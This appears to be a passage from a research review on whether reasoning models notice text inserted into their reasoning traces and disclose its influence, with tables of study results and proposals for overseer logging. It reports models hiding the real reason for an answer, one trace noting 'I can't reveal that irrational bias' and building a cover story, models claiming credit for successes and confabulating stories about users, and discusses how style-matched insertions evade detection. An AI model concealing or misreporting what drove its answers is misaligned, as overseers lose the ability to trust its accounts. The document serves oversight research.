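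### Detection inside real reasoning traces

To test Claude's thinking, Wang and colleagues put a thinking tag and some reasoning in the visible reply, because outsiders can't write in Claude's actual trace. When Opus explained why it had flagged such a passage, 97% of the explanations cited the passage's odd structure, usually the tag itself, which Opus seldom writes in answer to a casual question. An insertion in the actual trace would not have this structural cue.

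Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested whether four open-weight reasoning models, including gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V3.2, could tell if their reasoning traces were intact. They used real traces from mathematics, science and general questions, altered half of them, and warned the models that someone might have done so. The alterations included adding an irrelevant step, removing the second half of the trace, and replacing the whole trace with another model's. The models gave their judgement either after the reasoning or while they were still finishing it.

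Accuracy was generally a little above the 50% expected from guessing. Even with half of the trace missing, most results on the science and general questions were no better than chance. In early trials without a warning, the models did no better than chance.

The models were also about as good at spotting changes in another model's trace as in their own. Napa and colleagues conclude that the models notice odd reasoning in general and don't recognise their own reasoning. The researchers also told the models that a single step had changed and asked which one. Consistent with the conclusion, on one set of questions the models located an irrelevant added step 42.5% to 89.5% of the time, but almost never located a paraphrased or missing step.

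An advisor's judgement would be relevant to the question, which should make it harder to spot. In another version of the test, the added step was about the problem but didn't follow from the reasoning before it, just as an advisor's "So it's B" wouldn't follow from an argument for A. Accuracy dropped well below chance, so the models mostly called these altered traces intact.

### What models go by

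Models infer a passage's role more from its style than from its role tags. Ye and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read from a model's internal state which role the model was assigning to each token. The training data was identical web pages in different role tags, so the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. In an ordinary conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, the classifier put the probability that the model's reasoning was its own thinking at 85% on average. The average was 83% when the researchers removed every tag and 85% when they put the whole conversation in user tags.

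This weakens the assumption that labelling advice as the advisor's is enough to make the reasoner treat it as outside opinion. If a tool result reads like a train of thought ("Hmm, the steel only arrives in June, so…"), the model may represent it internally much like its own reasoning, even when it carries the advisor's name. A developer who wants the reasoner to treat advice as outside opinion should therefore have the advisor write like an outside party.

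The replacement traces in Napa and colleagues' experiment came from other reasoning models, so they had the general style of reasoning but not necessarily the style of the model that received them. The receiving models rarely objected to them.

The content of inserted text is another cue that models can use to recognise it. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) prefilled the opening of ten open-weight models' replies to harmful requests. They then asked the models, which had 3 to 70 billion parameters, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The question comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested whether models apologise for an unrelated word inserted into their reply.

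When the prefill changed whether a model refused, the models claimed the result as intended 25.3% of the time on average. Their reasons for disowning a reply were mostly about safety, so the other 75% may not reflect good detection of the prefill. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by editing six of the models to remove an internal direction associated with refusing harmful requests. The models then claimed prefilled and ordinary replies at nearly the same rate. In most cases, removing a random direction also reduced the difference, so refusal may not be the only factor. Still, much of the apparent recognition seems to come from the model inferring "I wouldn't say that". This inference would probably not help it recognise a harmless inserted verdict, such as one about a bridge, because it would have no reason to refuse.

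The answers also depended on which question the researchers asked. When asked whether anyone had tampered with the reply, three of the Qwen models said no almost every time, whether or not there had been a prefill. Training the models to answer the question about intention correctly didn't improve their answers about tampering.

Whether a model claims to have written something can also depend on whether the work succeeded. Wang and colleagues showed models records of software work and asked each model whether it had written the earlier messages. GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models were more likely to claim the successful attempts. A reasoner might therefore take credit for an advisor's good idea and disown a bad one, which would hinder someone looking for the cause of a failure.

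### Signals that the model doesn't put into words

A model's probabilities can register a foreign word even when its reply doesn't mention one. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, had 19 open-weight models answer simple factual questions. Whenever a model wrote "the", software replaced it with an unrelated word such as "canoe", and the model continued from there. Cetoli measured surprisal, which for a token with probability p is

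−ln p

Surprisal rises as a token becomes less probable, from 0.69 at a probability of 50% to 6.9 at 0.1%. The swaps stood out themselves and also disturbed the models' later predictions. For all 19 models, average surprisal over the eight tokens after each swap was higher than in an unaltered answer, by 0.06 to 0.54.

Between 1% and 46% of replies, depending on the model, said that a word was out of place. Fewer than 0.1% said that a word had been substituted. The others that commented usually explained the word as something innocent, such as a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. One model wrote "Rowboat" after a sentence about the days of the week, apologised, and claimed it had meant to say "That's all!". Most replies became incoherent or fixated on the word, so these crude swaps are very different from realistic advice. But the false apology resembles Opus's explanation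 that it had been overthinking.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a related signal in entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Models trained to act as assistants had three to four times lower entropy on their own text than on text from elsewhere. The entropy gap between a model's own answers and other models' answers to the same prompts was essentially absent at about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 (in the same units as surprisal) at about 70 billion. This seems to come partly from an internal measure of how surprising each incoming token is.

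When asked, models could also report that a reply contained a prefill, but they did this through a separate mechanism that operated only just before they had to answer. This may help explain why models that can detect inserted text rarely mention it unprompted.

### Fifty lists and a missing name

Unlike these experiments, *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* asked models why they gave their final answers. It used 50 requests for lists in which one item almost always appears, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. The researchers inserted a sentence in the trace telling the model to leave that item out, then asked the model why it was missing.

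The inserted sentences, called hints, came in two kinds. A plausible hint gave a mild reason, for example that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. An extreme hint gave a hostile one, that Einstein must be avoided because he was human and "I HATE HUMAN". Three open-weight models answered each request 100 times with each kind of hint and 100 times with none, producing 45,000 answers in total.

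An answer to the follow-up question counted as disclosure only if it gave the hint's reason and attributed that reason to the model's own decision. A language model classified the answers, and it agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 93.6% of a sample of 500. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Item mentioned: no hint | Item mentioned: plausible hint | Item mentioned: extreme hint | Disclosure: plausible hint | Disclosure: extreme hint |
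|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7 | 43.6 | 26.4 | 35.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8 | 7.1 | 8.1 | 70.9 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6 | 13.9 | 7.8 | 14.2 | 1.0 |

The hints cut mentions of the expected item from over 99% to between 7% and 44%. The researchers also tried ten of the requests with lists of three and eight items, and the hints still removed the expected item from about half or more of the lists.

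The paper's main finding, that models disclose the influence less than 10% of the time, applies to extreme hints. For plausible hints, which are much closer to what an advisor would supply, the three models disclosed it 40% of the time on average. Qwen3-235B disclosed it in most cases, though its rate varied from 16% to 99% between requests.

Disclosure may also have been more common than the table suggests. The paper says both that the models were asked the follow-up question only when an answer left out the item and that they were asked it after all 30,000 answers with a hint. If the second description is correct, the rates include answers that had already mentioned the item and so had no omission to explain. DeepSeek-R1 left the item out of only 56.4% of its answers after plausible hints, so its disclosure rate among the answers that omitted it could be as high as 63%.

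A model also can't report inserted text that is no longer in its context. In the published examples, the reasoning trace was still in the conversation when the user asked the follow-up question. In ordinary use, software often drops the trace after each answer, so even an honest model would have to guess if asked on the next turn why it answered B.

### The same hint in three places

The researchers also compared positions, using a single request to DeepSeek-R1. They asked for the five most important American presidents and gave the model an extreme hint to leave out Lincoln. In the hint, they described this as "not the user's request, but my own decision".

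| Where the hint stood | How the model's reasoning described it | Why Lincoln was missing, according to the reply |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | The user's wish | The user had asked for it |
| Developer's instructions | A note in "the assistant's think section" | Historical criteria |
| Reasoning trace | "My own decision" | Historical criteria |

Lincoln was missing from the list in all three cases, but the model named the real cause only when the hint was in the user's message. It did so even though the hint included an explicit statement that it was not from the user. The tags or the position evidently affected the result here, although Ye and colleagues found that style usually has a greater effect.

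This supports the case for labelling advice so that the reasoner knows where a judgement came from and can say so. But it is only one example, and the hint was abusive and bizarre. A model has an obvious reason to attribute such a hint to the user if it can, but no comparable reason to do so with an ordinary judgement about a bridge.

### Concealment or confabulation

The researchers describe the missing disclosures as concealment, which implies that the model knows why it left Einstein out and hides the reason. The model may instead be confabulating, that is, producing a plausible explanation without consulting the real cause. The explanation is false in both cases, but the remedies differ. Training might reduce concealment, since it is a problem of honesty, but a model that confabulates has no accurate account to give, even if pressed to be honest.

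There is some direct evidence of concealment. After one extreme hint, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning recalled its "private vendetta", added "I can't reveal that irrational bias" and worked out a cover story about the dates of Einstein's work. Qwen3-235B reported plausible hints four times as often as extreme ones, which is also consistent with hiding embarrassing reasons.

However, the set-up of that example encouraged secrecy. In the instructions, the developer told the model that its thinking was private and that the user couldn't see it without permission. The hint also supplied a hateful first-person narrator, and such a character would hide the motive. In another example with the same instructions, the model presented the omission in its reasoning as a deliberate provocation meant to start a discussion, and didn't mention hiding anything. Two examples can't show how often models knowingly hide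 a hint.

Training against hateful language may also explain part of the gap in disclosure between the extreme and plausible hints. A model that avoids writing "I hate humans" to a user will fail to disclose an extreme hint, whether or not it intends to deceive. But this can't explain why Qwen3-8B disclosed only 14.2% of the plausible hints, which contained little that such training would discourage it from repeating. Cetoli's models had nothing to gain by accepting responsibility for words that software had inserted.

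The researchers looked for further evidence in the activations of Qwen3-8B, the numbers inside the model as it computes. They compared contrasting examples of sycophancy, malice and dishonesty to find a direction in the activations corresponding to each trait. They then measured how closely the activations lined up with each direction while the model explained its omissions. The strongest correlation for any item was 0.56 for sycophancy, 0.44 for malice and 0.41 for dishonesty.

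These measurements show that two things occurred together, but they can't establish that the model was lying. The researchers didn't alter the directions to see whether disclosure changed. A user who asks why Einstein is missing sounds dissatisfied, and almost any polite reply might register as eager to please. Ruling this out would require the same measurements for explanations where the model concealed nothing, but Qwen3-8B disclosed so few extreme hints that there are hardly any honest explanations to compare. Dishonesty also had the lowest of the three correlations, which gives little support to the claim that the model deceived deliberately.

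### A false belief with no text behind it

Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, elicited false explanations from a model by changing its activations and leaving the text alone. The model therefore had no inserted sentence to hide, but the intervention differs from an advisor's, which inserts text.

The experiment used requests for haiku. Ou recorded a model's activations as it prepared to write about one topic, such as a quark, and removed the part common to other prompts. Ou then gave the same model a request for a haiku about a cellphone and added what was left, v, to its activations h at the last few positions of the prompt, across a range of layers:

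h ← h + v

After that, the model wrote without further interference. Every word of the conversation still referred to a cellphone.

Ou tested six open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, each on eight pairs of topics. When told to repeat the request word for word, the models named the injected topic in 47 of the 48 combinations of model and topic pair. For the four models whose poems Ou could score reliably, 99% of the haiku were about the injected topic.

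Ou then added warnings to the prompt, including one that named the true topic. No more than 4% of the haiku returned to the true topic alone. The reasoning often mentioned a conflict and explained it with an invented story about the user. For example, R1-Qwen-7B wrote that the user had "corrected themselves", which the user had not done. Such stories appeared in 8% of its traces after a vague warning and 46% after one that named the true topic. Most of the other traces simply asserted the injected topic.

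Ou compares this to choice blindness, in which people give fluent reasons for a choice they never made. The comparison supports the view that a model can explain itself falsely without hiding anything, but it doesn't prove that this happened with the lists. The haiku models could still read the true request, but nothing in the text showed them that someone had altered their activations. The list models could see the hint in their traces and sometimes referred to it.

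The results also don't show how firmly a model will defend an advisor's text. When Ou put the competing request in the prompt as ordinary text, the same kind of warning corrected its effect. An overseer could also find inserted text, whereas nothing in the saved conversation distinguishes an altered haiku run from a normal one.

### Advice in the reasoner's own style

The imitation experiment with Opus suggests that the reasoner would be much less likely to recognise an insertion as foreign if the advisor studied the reasoner's past traces and wrote "So it's B" exactly as the reasoner would. If later asked who wrote the insertion, the reasoner would probably answer confidently that it wrote the text itself.

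The advice might also change more answers, but this is less certain. Ye and colleagues found that text which sounds like a role gains some of that role's authority, so advice that reads like reasoning should have more influence than advice that reads like a web page. Copying a particular model's style may add little further influence. Wang and colleagues found that rewording had almost no effect on resistance, and Li and Goyal found that recovery differed little whether misleading reasoning came from the same model or another. Matching the reasoner's style therefore seems to make an insertion much harder to trace, but it may be only slightly more effective.

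A developer could instead warn the reasoner. Wang and colleagues used the developer's instructions to tell the model that someone might have inserted text in its replies, and that it should continue as normal if the text sounded like its own. With this warning, Opus's detection rose by 24 to 28 percentage points and its resistance by 17 to 45. Opus also departed more often from an earlier reply that nobody had altered, in 12% of cases, up from 1%.

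The warning is less suitable for an advisor system because it applies to good advice as well as bad. All the inserted text in that experiment needed to be rejected, but a reasoner with the same instructions might also reject a correct sentence about the steel and go back to the ten-week estimate. Labelling the advice and giving the advisor's record would be more informative, if the reasoner can use that information.

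### What an overseer could record

Because a model's account of its own text is so unreliable, the software that inserts the text has to record the insertion. It could store the exact text, its position in the trace, the advisor's name and version, and what the advisor received. It should also store any of the reasoner's text that it deleted. In the bridge example, a reader could then see that the reasoner wrote the ten-week estimate, the advisor added "So it's B", and the reasoner wrote everything after that.

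Software could also put the disclosure in the answer. In Anthropic's example of its advisor tool, the reasoner presented the advisor's design without mentioning the advisor. A line generated by the software, such as "This answer was prepared with advice from a second model", wouldn't depend on the reasoner recognising or reporting the advice. It would show that the reasoner had received advice, but not whether the advice affected the answer.

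To measure that, an overseer can run the reasoner again from the same point without the insertion. In the earlier notation, with trace r and inserted advice s, the effect on the answer B is

P(B | q, [r, s]) − P(B | q, r)

Suppose the reasoner answers B in 16 of 20 continuations with the advice and 6 of 20 without it. The estimated effect is 80% − 30% = 50 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 27 points. Running this check on every question would take a lot of compute, but it would be practical for a random sample and for answers that turned out to be wrong. It also doesn't rely on the model's stated judgement of the advice, which may have little to do with whether the model adopts it.

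Keeping the reasoner's token probabilities as well could help reveal an insertion that nobody logged. Software can feed a finished trace back through the model and calculate the surprisal of each token. A run of tokens that the model would hardly ever have chosen is worth checking. But models sometimes choose unlikely words themselves, a short verdict contains too few tokens for a dependable average, and text that imitates the reasoner well will look ordinary. The method also requires the model's probabilities and full trace, which only the company has for closed models.

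No record of the text would reveal a change like Ou's. To detect one, an overseer would have to compare the answer with the original request, stored where the altered model can't affect it. This is easy when the user asked for a haiku about a cellphone and got one about a quark, but much harder when the question has no obvious right answer. Developers are most likely to want an advisor's intuition on those harder questions.
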